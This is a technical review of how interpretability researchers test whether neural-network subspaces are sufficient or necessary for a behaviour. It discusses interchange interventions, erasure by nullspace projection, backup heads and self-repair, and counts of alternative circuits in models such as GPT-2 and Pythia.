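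Component boundaries matter in the same way whenever two disjoint subspaces A and B both pass the interchange test. Swapping A from input q into input p produces the same activation as swapping everything except A from p into q. If A passes, that activation gives q's answer, so swapping everything except A doesn't change the answer. B lies within that larger space, so B passes the test while the space around it fails, which is the characteristic pattern of the illusion. The same argument applies with A and B exchanged. Comparing a subspace with the space around it therefore can't show which of the two the network uses, unless the architecture gives a reason to draw the boundary in one place rather than another.

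Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their illusory toy direction looks like the real one after a rotation. They defend the usual boundaries between components because attention heads and MLPs do observably different kinds of work. They also accept that the layer-8 MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position and cancel each other. They think this is unlikely because random weights give the same result, strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and the same would have to be true of every MLP along the route.

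Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and they point out that the logit measure can exaggerate effects. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a loss of about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components share this job, so no single one should be expected to flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this point, because DAS scored 0% on each attention head of layer 8 when tested alone, including the two heads whose removal did the most damage.

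The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. That experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to make the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues expect that many directions could do this but few would work on other facts. The experiment on names is better evidence because it used new names and a new template.

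The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues' own DAS runs flipped about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% when applied to the MLP. Geiger later became a co-author of the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. The groups still dispute whether a direction like the one in the MLP is a false finding or a true one about latent causal structure. For causal degeneracy, it is enough to know that a swap along this direction can shift the answer and that there is little sign GPT-2 uses it on ordinary prompts.

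Even a direction that the network does use can look stronger than it is. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned interventions with swapping the whole activation at the same place. In that comparison, the accepted direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole-activation swap (140.7% versus 123.6%).

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes avoiding the illusion by dividing activation space into subspaces that share as little information as possible, so that swapping one of them rarely creates an unnatural combination. In the two-coordinate example, the coordinate along v and the one perpendicular to it are equal on every ordinary input, so this method would reject the division. It would also reject a division between two real copies of a variable, since they share all their information, which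 is a drawback when looking for degeneracy.

### When unnatural activations matter

No ordinary input produces the activation (0, 1) in the first example. Grant and colleagues extend their disc example to almost any shape. Swapping coordinates between enough pairs of activations will produce some results outside the natural set, unless that set is a box aligned with the coordinates.

Whether a swap's departure from the network's usual activations matters depends on the claim. A departure doesn't undermine a claim about what determines the output if it lies in the null space, or if it changes only the size of a coordinate and later layers use only the sign. Either kind could still mislead someone who wants to know how the individual weights and units in the next layer work.

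Their small example network shows the harmful case. It has three units, each active only when its weighted input is positive, and it outputs "class A" if any unit is active. Natural class-A activations switch on the first or second unit, and natural class-B activations switch on none. The experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages to two class-B activations. The network then classifies both as class A, so the intervention appears to succeed. However, one switches on the first unit, as a class-A input might, while the other switches on the third unit, which no natural input activates.

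Grant and colleagues check whether the network itself uses the second subspace by projecting the altered activations onto the line between the two natural class-A activations. This check is too strict, because the projection removes the effect for both altered activations, including the one that used an ordinary unit.

An unnatural activation can also cause unintended behaviour that appears only in some contexts. The researchers add a third answer, class C, and a context signal that favours it. The activation that uses the third unit gives class A when the signal is below 0.75 and class C when it is higher. Natural activations don't give class C until the signal exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would see only the intended behaviour.

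To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues use the extra loss term mentioned earlier, which at a small weight kept a language model's altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They call it the counterfactual latent loss. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the values the altered activation is supposed to have. The loss penalises differences in position or direction between the altered activation and that average.

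They also tested a version that applies only to the subspaces under study, on synthetic data with ten classes. The distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS training to 0.007 with this version, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. This version also did better when they fitted the subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across these runs, distance during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign, at least in simple settings, but the researchers emphasise that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

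The size of the edit is an even weaker guide. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that an interchange along one direction never moves an activation further than the distance between the two natural activations. In the two-coordinate example, the edit has length 1.41 and the natural activations are 2 apart, yet the edit activates the dormant coordinate.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

These subspaces are all linear, but networks may store some variables non-linearly. An experimenter could allow for this by replacing the rotation in DAS with any reversible function. The function turns the activation into a new list of numbers, the experimenter swaps some of them, and the function's inverse turns the list back into an activation.

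Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. If the function can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
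4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Every activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough function can in effect look up the two inputs behind a swap and select an activation that gives the required answer. The function itself then carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call their construction an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a function from data.

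Their experiments, which used reversible neural networks as the maps, show that such a map can often be learned. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, they found the intermediate steps with linear maps in early layers, but no longer by the third. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so where the steps appeared to be depended on the type of map. In an untrained version of the network, the most complex maps still scored above 80%.

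Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results in language models, using the name-completion task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps approached this accuracy only as the model learned the task.

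The learned map failed on the test set when it shared no names with the training set. In the small network, even non-linear maps stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object, although more experiments suggested that the maps were just not powerful enough.

One algorithm can store a variable once and another can store it twice, and both give the right answers. The theorem implies that the same network can match both algorithms if the maps are unrestricted, so a perfect score can't show whether the network has one copy or two. A claim about a second copy therefore has to specify which maps are allowed. Other researchers can test a claim about "a second subspace of four dimensions, found by rotation", but "a second representation" is not specific enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the corresponding philosophical point that a claim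 about which computation a system implements depends on which operations on the system count as evidence.

Restricting the maps to linear ones helps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable under study. More expressive maps raise the risk, and in one case the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a finding doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the model may represent it non-linearly.

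### Inputs on which the match holds

An interchange score of 0.78 could mean that a subspace carries the variable noisily on all inputs, or that it carries it perfectly on some inputs and not at all on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by looking at individual pairs of inputs. They connect two inputs if swapping works in both directions, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they test whether the division holds for new inputs by training a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to.

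One demonstration of the method uses a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃". DAS found a subspace that seemed to carry the final answer, with an accuracy of 0.78. But the swaps worked among inputs where "o₁ and o₂" was false. On those inputs the answer is the same as o₃, and the subspace carried o₃ rather than the answer.

A calculation supports this. If the subspace carries only o₃, a swap fails when o₃ is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs has o₁ and o₂ both true. Each condition is true half the time, independently of the others, so this happens in about 19% of pairs (0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The expected accuracy is therefore about 0.81, close to the observed accuracy. A second subspace with a fairly high score may therefore carry a different variable that often agrees with the intended one.

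Li and colleagues examined how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves an item from a list of ten groups, such as who filled a cup with what. The hypothesis was that the model keeps track of the group's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The swaps worked mainly for the first three groups and the last one, and failed for those in the middle. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which the swaps worked 98% of the time.

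High scores within a group can be misleading. For a subspace meant to carry the language spoken in a city, accuracy was 14.3% overall but around 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. When both cities have the same language, even a swap that does nothing succeeds. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace preserves little more than a few coarse clusters.

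The same method can also compare two candidate subspaces pair by pair, which their average scores can't do.

### The checks in order

1. **Natural variation.** Record activations on ordinary inputs and see whether the coordinates in the subspace differ with the value of the variable. Repeat this for the part that later layers read. If only the inert part varies, the swap relies on a dormant route. Also find out which components write to the subspace. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that only the heads already known to carry the name's position wrote different values along the residual-stream direction.
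2. **The enclosing component.** Swap the whole attention head or MLP that contains the subspace. If the subspace has an effect and the component has none, the route is either dormant or normally cancelled. In the residual stream, swapping everything also swaps the first subspace, so success there is no evidence for the second. To test for a backup, hold the first subspace at its average during this check.
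3. **Distance from normal activations.** Compare the altered activations with natural ones that have the intended value, using the distances among natural activations as a baseline. Measure directions that affect the output separately from inert ones, and look for units that become active only after the swap.
4. **Held-out inputs.** Use new names, templates and contexts, and score only pairs whose answers should differ. Check which pairs succeed for each subspace as well as how many.
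5. **An untrained network.** Repeat the whole search on random weights, with the same class of maps, the same number of dimensions and the same amount of training. Randomise the enclosing component alone as well, as Makelov and colleagues did, because a trained network around a random component can still produce the effect. If the random version scores as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence that the network learned to use the subspace.

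## How to test whether a subspace is necessary

A network may use a subspace on ordinary inputs without needing it, because something else can produce the same behaviour. So if the behaviour survives when we ablate the subspace, we can't tell from that ablation alone whether the network wasn't using the subspace or something else did the job in its absence.

### The four-way test

Suppose A and B are candidate subspaces for the same variable. The experimenter measures accuracy with both intact, with only A removed, with only B removed, and with both removed. The accuracies below are invented examples from a task where guessing scores 0.50.

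| Condition | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0 |
| Without A | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Without B | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Without both | 0.55 | 0.40 |

If A and B made separate contributions to accuracy, removing both would cost about 0.03. The excess joint loss is the amount by which the real cost exceeds that:

excess = loss without both − loss without A − loss without B = 0.40 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.37

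So neither subspace is necessary, but the network needs at least one of them to do the task. Someone who ran only the two single ablations might have concluded that both are irrelevant.

Removing both subspaces also deletes more dimensions than removing one, which can do damage by itself. A fair comparison therefore includes removing A together with a random subspace the size of B, and B together with a random subspace the size of A. If A and B aren't orthogonal, the experimenter has to project out their combined span in one step, because removing one after the other can leave a component in the subspace removed first. For example, removing (1, 0) from the activation (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and then removing (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along (1, 0).

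A negative excess can mean that A and B are two steps of one route, like switches in series. Removing either might lower accuracy to 0.55, and removing both would leave it there, so the excess would be 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. Some papers instead take a negative excess as a sign of redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, does so on the grounds that each head partly compensates for the other. But compensation keeps the single losses small, so it should make the joint loss larger than their sum.

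*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in a language model, has the same problem. It calls one pair of heads "strongly redundant" because removing both had an effect of 0.004, while their separate effects added up to 0.019. At least one head must have had an effect of 0.0095 or more on its own, so also removing the other undid over half of that effect. This could happen if the heads oppose each other, but not if one is a backup for the other.

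The result also depends on how the ablation is implemented. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares ablating each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small before and after the layer's output projection. The projection mixes the heads' outputs, so only ablating before it isolates a single head. The effects of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057).

### Why accuracy can exaggerate the excess

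An answer counts as correct however small its lead in logits, so accuracy can stay the same when one subspace is removed and fall only when the second is removed too. The margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, is a more sensitive measure. Suppose the margin has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, and A and B each contribute 2.

| Condition | Mean margin | Accuracy |
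|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 1.000 |
| Without A | 2 | 0.977 |
| Without B | 2 | 0.977 |
| Without both | 0 | 0.500 |

The excess is 0.45 in accuracy but zero in the margin. A and B behave like the two copies in the adding reader. Either one is usually enough, but neither does anything new when the other is missing. The accuracy result shows that the behaviour survives the loss of either subspace, but not that one subspace takes over from the other.

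The invented accuracies in the first table are harder to explain this way. If margins follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, those accuracies correspond to mean margins of 1.64, 1.48, 1.55 and 0.13 standard deviations. The separate losses in mean margin add up to 0.26 standard deviations and the joint loss is 1.52, so most of the excess remains.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use raw logits partly because converting them to probabilities would make the measured effect depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Even logits don't add up perfectly, because the final normalisation step rescales everything that remains after an ablation.

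### Iterative nullspace projection

The four-way test needs a candidate for B. Without one, the experimenter can try to remove every direction from which a linear probe can read the variable. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2020, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable at one layer.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation. A probe for K classes has up to K − 1 directions to remove.
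3. Fit a new probe from scratch on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

The removed directions span a subspace, and deleting it makes the variable impossible to decode linearly at that layer. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used this erasure in a method they called amnesic probing, in which they removed the subspace while the model was running and measured how its behaviour changed.

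You can't infer the number of copies from the number of steps. With two copies of y, the activation is (y, y). If the probe reads only the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves (0, y), so the method needs a second step. If the probe weights both coordinates equally, its direction is the diagonal, where all the activations lie, so removing it leaves (0, 0) in one step.

### Refitting the probe

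Many experimenters remove only the first direction they find. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested what remains after that removal in small four-layer networks: transformers, recurrent networks, and two versions of Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. The networks had to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (Parity), how deeply brackets were nested, and the result of composing permutations of three objects.

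Jiang deleted one probe direction and then fitted a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For a transformer on the bracket task, both probes scored 1.000. Deleting the direction still reduced the networks' accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third. On the other two tasks, the reduction was between 0 and 4.9%, which made the representation look unimportant.

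Neither result shows whether the network could work without the variable, because the variable was still there. But the large drop shows that the frozen network depended on that particular direction.

Jiang then ran iterative nullspace projection and deleted the whole subspace. On Parity and permutations, this removed 78–98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. Most of the above-chance accuracy in those nine combinations therefore depended on representations that had looked unimportant in the single-direction test.

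The results below are from the same test on two pretrained language models fine-tuned for these tasks. Relative loss is (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

| Model and task | Mean directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative loss | Loss with a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 255 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
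| Pythia-160M, brackets | 256 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 256 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

If a model's accuracy on Parity is 0.98 before the deletion, losses of 0.71 and 0.89 leave it at about 0.64 and 0.55. Jiang says the random subspaces had 256 dimensions for both models. Pythia's erasures removed an average of only 140 dimensions on Parity, which makes the comparison stricter for that model. Results varied a lot across four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity.

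Part of the Parity result is close to guaranteed. The probe's target is also the answer the model has to give, and the erasures were in the last three of Pythia's 12 layers and the last two of Mamba's 24. Only a normalisation step and a linear output head follow the last layer, so if no linear classifier can recover the answer from that layer's output, the output head can hardly do so either. Erasing an intermediate variable at an earlier layer would be a more demanding test.

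Jiang also identifies two ways a single-direction ablation can mislead. First, converting a probe from standardised features back to the original coordinates can tilt it towards coordinates that barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02% loss from deleting it means little. Second, the probe and the ablation may act on different vectors, because some software returns a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream.

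### What erasure leaves open

Deleting 256 of 768 dimensions removes a third of the space, along with any other information those dimensions carry. Deleting a random subspace of that size removed 42% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy on the bracket task. In the smaller networks, Jiang could compare losses after deleting only 32 directions. The transformer lost 83% on the bracket task, compared with 4% for a random subspace.

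A random subspace of equal size isn't a complete control, because the erased subspace may hold more of the activations' variance. Jiang matched random directions for variance in the single-direction tests but matched the subspaces only for size. Using random subspaces with equal variance, and also testing the network on an unrelated task, would help separate the effect of losing the variable from general damage to the network.

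Erasure can also be incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained models reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the loss that full erasure would cause. That is reasonable for the variable itself, but erasure also damages other content, which inflates the estimate. Non-linear traces of the variable may survive even a complete linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues found in 2022 that blocking one kind of non-linear probe didn't protect against another.

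A successful erasure can still leave it unclear whether a subspace is necessary. In one small Mamba network, on Parity, a new probe scored only 0.514 after 23 deletions, yet the network lost no accuracy. The deletions were in the last layer, where little computation remained that could decode a non-linear trace, so the result is hard to explain.

Later layers may also rebuild an erased variable. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied how the model AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift, a measure related to its distance, from brightness measurements and images. The model uses the galaxy's spatial extent, since replacing each image with a compact spot of the same brightness lowered R², the share of variance explained, from 0.931 to 0.556, and the estimates worsened most for the most extended galaxies.

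One attention head in the first block encoded spatial extent best, with a probe R² of 0.767, but removing it changed redshift R² by less than 0.002. A probe on the other eleven heads reached 0.771. Zhang and colleagues then erased spatial extent from the block's output, averaged over all the image and brightness tokens, which cut the probe's R² from 0.903 to 0. After the next attention layer, the probe's R² was back at 0.909.

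The averaging may explain the recovery, since individual tokens could still carry the information. But the rebuilt version did not fully replace the original. A probe for redshift at the end of the encoder lost 0.054 in R², compared with 0.011 for a control erasure with shuffled labels. To test whether the whole network needs a variable, an experiment therefore has to keep erasing it at later layers and check individual tokens as well as averages.

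The network may not use all 140 directions from which a variable can be read. Some may be inert, and others may matter only in combination. A large loss from erasing the whole subspace shows only that something in it was needed. To look for degeneracy, an experimenter could divide the erased subspace into two parts and apply the four-way test to them.

### Compensation during the run

In 2022, Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small, which were early evidence that networks can compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) extended this finding to whole layers of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla and introduced a toy model with two explanations for why an ablation might have no effect.

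In the toy model, one component has the value x = u, a later component computes f, and the output is y = x + f. In the erasure version, f is always −x, so y is 0 before and after x is ablated. In the self-repair version, f is 0 while x is intact and u after x is ablated, so y remains u. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both versions, but only the self-repair version has a second route that supplies u.

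Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for removing single attention heads on ordinary text. They subtracted the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit from the total change in that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have compensated for 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the contribution removed.

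"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" attributes perhaps 30% of the recovery after a head is removed to the final normalisation step. Removing a head tends to shorten the activation vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. This restores part of the logit without any second subspace carrying the head's information. Another part of the recovery comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and erase less when the head is gone.

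*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of the four-way pattern. On name-completion prompts, removing GPT-2's three main copying heads lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

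To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but kept the backups' outputs fixed at their values from the intact run. This removed a further 0.57 of the margin, so the backups' increased contribution had helped preserve the behaviour.

They also prove that measurements on individual components of the intact model can miss a backup entirely. In their example, which works like the fallback reader, the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the main route works and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup. While q = 1, these measurements can't distinguish b from a disconnected component.

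To address this, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's ablation effect with the main heads present and again without them, then rank candidates by the increase. This ranking identified the eight backup heads with an area under the curve of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The ranking's score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads. The same comparison would work for subspaces, by measuring each candidate's effect with and without A.

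### Was the backup already active?

When a later component's contribution rises after an ablation, the damage may have recruited that component, or the component may already have been opposing the removed signal, so that its opposition disappeared with the signal. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the component was already opposing the signal. They vary the strength of the ablation, λ, instead of only switching it on or off, and track each later component's contribution as λ changes.

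Their task was to judge statements true or false. They first found one or two "core" neurons in each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the answer. A dose of +1 leaves the core at its natural value, −1 gives it the value from the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 puts it halfway between. If another component switches on only when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If its coupling to the core is constant, the contribution should follow a line:

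E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. The component contributes −1.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the core carries no signal. If we compared only these two values, the component would look like a recruited backup, even though its response to the core never changed.

Of 81 downstream directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On GPT-2's name-completion task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

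This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is a coupling already present in the intact model. It is weaker evidence against recruitment in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions with readable links to truth or falsity and studied only the four larger models on one task. They also found that the linear rule fails for doses beyond −1, and some of their fits leave a third of the variation unexplained.

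Both kinds of compensation can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backups contributed more, and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so removing a retrieval head must affect them at least partly through other routes.

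A component that only stops opposing A is not a second location for the variable. At λ = 0, the core has the same value for both statements, so any remaining contribution depends on information that arrived by another route. A positive value of "own" is therefore closer to what causal degeneracy requires than a negative slope is. The stricter test is still to hold A at its average and check whether interchanges on B control the answer.

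The dose scale also shows a problem with ablation to zero. Suppose the core's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting the core to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which goes past the value for "false", and gives the false statement a dose of +2, which strengthens its original signal. Setting the core to 2, the average, removes the difference between the statements. In a four-way test, a badly chosen replacement value could produce an interaction unrelated to backups.

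### Ablate and rescue

An experimenter can remove two components and then restore one, instead of removing one at a time. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) does this in a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams. Each stream occupies its own part of the combined activation, so the four are disjoint subspaces by construction, although learned weights mix them between layers.

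They set two streams to zero at one layer, measured how far the model's predictions moved in KL divergence, then restored one stream from a saved run. Recovery is the share of the divergence that this removes. They used divergence instead of accuracy because the model passed their check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, too few for a stable accuracy score.

Streams 0 and 2 could each make up for much of the loss. Restoring stream 0 without stream 2 recovered 80.6%, and restoring stream 2 without stream 0 recovered 74.8%. The difference was larger for streams 1 and 3. Restoring stream 3 without stream 1 recovered 82.4%, but restoring stream 1 without stream 3 recovered only 66.6%. Peng and colleagues found no pair in which both streams together were sufficient but neither was sufficient alone.

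Restoring one of two missing streams leaves only the other missing, so these figures cover all four combinations of the two streams being present or missing. The next table converts the figures into losses, as percentages of the loss from removing both streams.

| Streams | Only the first missing | Only the second missing | Excess joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 25.2 | 19.4 | 55.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 17.6 | 33.4 | 49.0 |
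| 2 and 3 | 28.5 | 27.2 | 44.3 |
| 0 and 1 | 41.3 | 15.6 | 43.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 18.9 | 41.5 | 39.6 |
| 0 and 3 | 33.6 | 28.9 | 37.6 |

Every pair has a large excess, but KL divergence could produce this without any compensation. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. Each single loss is 25% of the joint loss, so the two add up to only half of it, and the excess is the other 50%. Streams with unequal contributions would produce asymmetric recovery in the same way. This calculation is only a rough guide, because removing two of four streams is a large change. Still, the results fit streams whose effects add up about as well as streams that compensate for each other. Repeating the experiment with logit differences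 instead of KL divergence would help decide between these explanations.

### Copies or one distributed code

Removing a single unit may have no effect, either because the network has many copies of the same computation or because many units share one computation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) compared these possibilities in a specially designed 125-million-parameter transformer. Some of its MLP units compute a soft version of "A and B". Removing any one of these units barely changed the model's prediction loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats, which is a large increase.

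Oskin removed these units from one layer at a time, then added back an r-dimensional approximation of their combined output. If the units are copies of a few operations, a small r should be enough. At the first layer, four dimensions restored 95% of the effect, with about 180 units per operation. At layers 9 and 10 (numbered from 0 to 11), the approximation needed about 256 dimensions, and no single unit matched any of the important operations well.

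The first-layer result is convincing evidence of copying between units. The estimate for the late layers is less certain, because the approximation appears to add dimensions in order of variance, and variance was a poor guide to importance. At layer 10, the largest component restored only 3.7% of the lost performance. The approximation might add an important direction with little variance only near the end, so the code could have far fewer than 256 causally important dimensions. Oskin also trained only one model of each kind.

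Many units can carry copies of a variable that the residual stream holds along only one direction. If 180 units all write along the same direction, the residual stream contains the sum of their contributions. Removing one unit has little effect, while removing the direction removes the contribution of all 180. Jiang makes the same distinction between redundancy across components and redundancy across directions for attention heads.

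*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends ablating directions instead of units. In the paper's model, removing the output of a unit that separates function words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, because many other units carried the same feature.

The rank of the combined output doesn't show whether several subspaces are each sufficient. A 256-dimensional code could work only as a whole, or two separate halves of it could each support the behaviour alone. To find out, an experimenter would have to test different parts of the code with the rest removed.

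## How many alternatives there are, and when they occur

Forbidding the first subspace and searching again can reveal one more alternative, but it doesn't show how many there are. Some researchers therefore test every candidate in a limited set, or extract an explanation many times and compare the results. Nearly all of them count either groups of neurons or circuits (sets of connections between a network's components). Few have counted subspaces in general.

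### Counting neurons and counting subspaces

The largest number of mutually orthogonal subspaces that all pass is a more useful figure than the total number that pass. The total wouldn't mean much, because if one direction passes by some margin, so do all the directions close to it. It also can't be found by testing every subspace, the way a computer can test all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, because even a two-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions.

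Counts of neurons have a similar problem. Suppose that twelve neurons contribute equally to an answer and that any four of them are enough to change it. Then 3,797 of the 4,096 subsets are sufficient, and 495 of those are minimal, meaning that removing any neuron would make them insufficient. At most three sufficient subsets can be disjoint, since three groups of four use all twelve neurons. If all twelve neurons write along the same direction, the residual stream holds the result along only that direction. The number of alternatives could therefore defensibly be given as 3,797, 495, three or one.

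Disjoint groups of neurons in one layer span orthogonal subspaces of that layer's MLP activations. If two such groups both pass the same test, the network is causally degenerate in that activation space under that test, but not necessarily in the residual stream. Groups spread over several layers don't meet the definition, which requires a single layer.

Failing to find disjoint groups of neurons is also only weak evidence against degeneracy, because a variable can lie at an angle to the neurons, as in the toy network with the 20-degree rotation. Testing every subset of neurons would miss any pair of subspaces that both lie at an angle.

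### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues made the most complete count in 2025, using small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as the most systematic demonstration that explanations of a network need not be unique. The networks were small enough to test every candidate explanation, using two search strategies:

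- The circuit-first strategy looks for parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour, then asks what each part computes.
- The algorithm-first strategy starts with an algorithm for the task, then looks for places in the network whose activity matches its steps.

Both strategies produced more than one valid explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match it in different subspaces. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with network size.

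One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron holds 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. If we count any value above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or". If we set the cutoff at 1.5, it computes "and". The activity is the same in both cases, so this kind of non-uniqueness doesn't involve a second location.

The finding that one algorithm can match different subspaces is the closest to causal degeneracy. However, many successful matches don't imply many separate locations, because two different matching subspaces can overlap or be in different layers. The limit on interchange scores described earlier also makes it hard for two disjoint subspaces at the same layer to both match.

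### Every subset of twelve neurons

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published an example from the language model Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". When the researchers removed 18 neurons they had identified as a "Lion King" group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

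This shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether a different group would have had the same effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated this with similar questions in three smaller models, but didn't test Goodfire's neurons.

Each question required two steps. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Each subset was patched at the last token with its values from a prompt that asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" in this example. A subset was sufficient if patching it made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

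| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where all 12 neurons were sufficient | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest sufficient subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Smallest sufficient subset for *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions with disjoint sufficient subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last row leaves out questions where even the whole group failed. Patching 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer. The full group was rarely necessary, and in many cases two separate parts of it were each enough.

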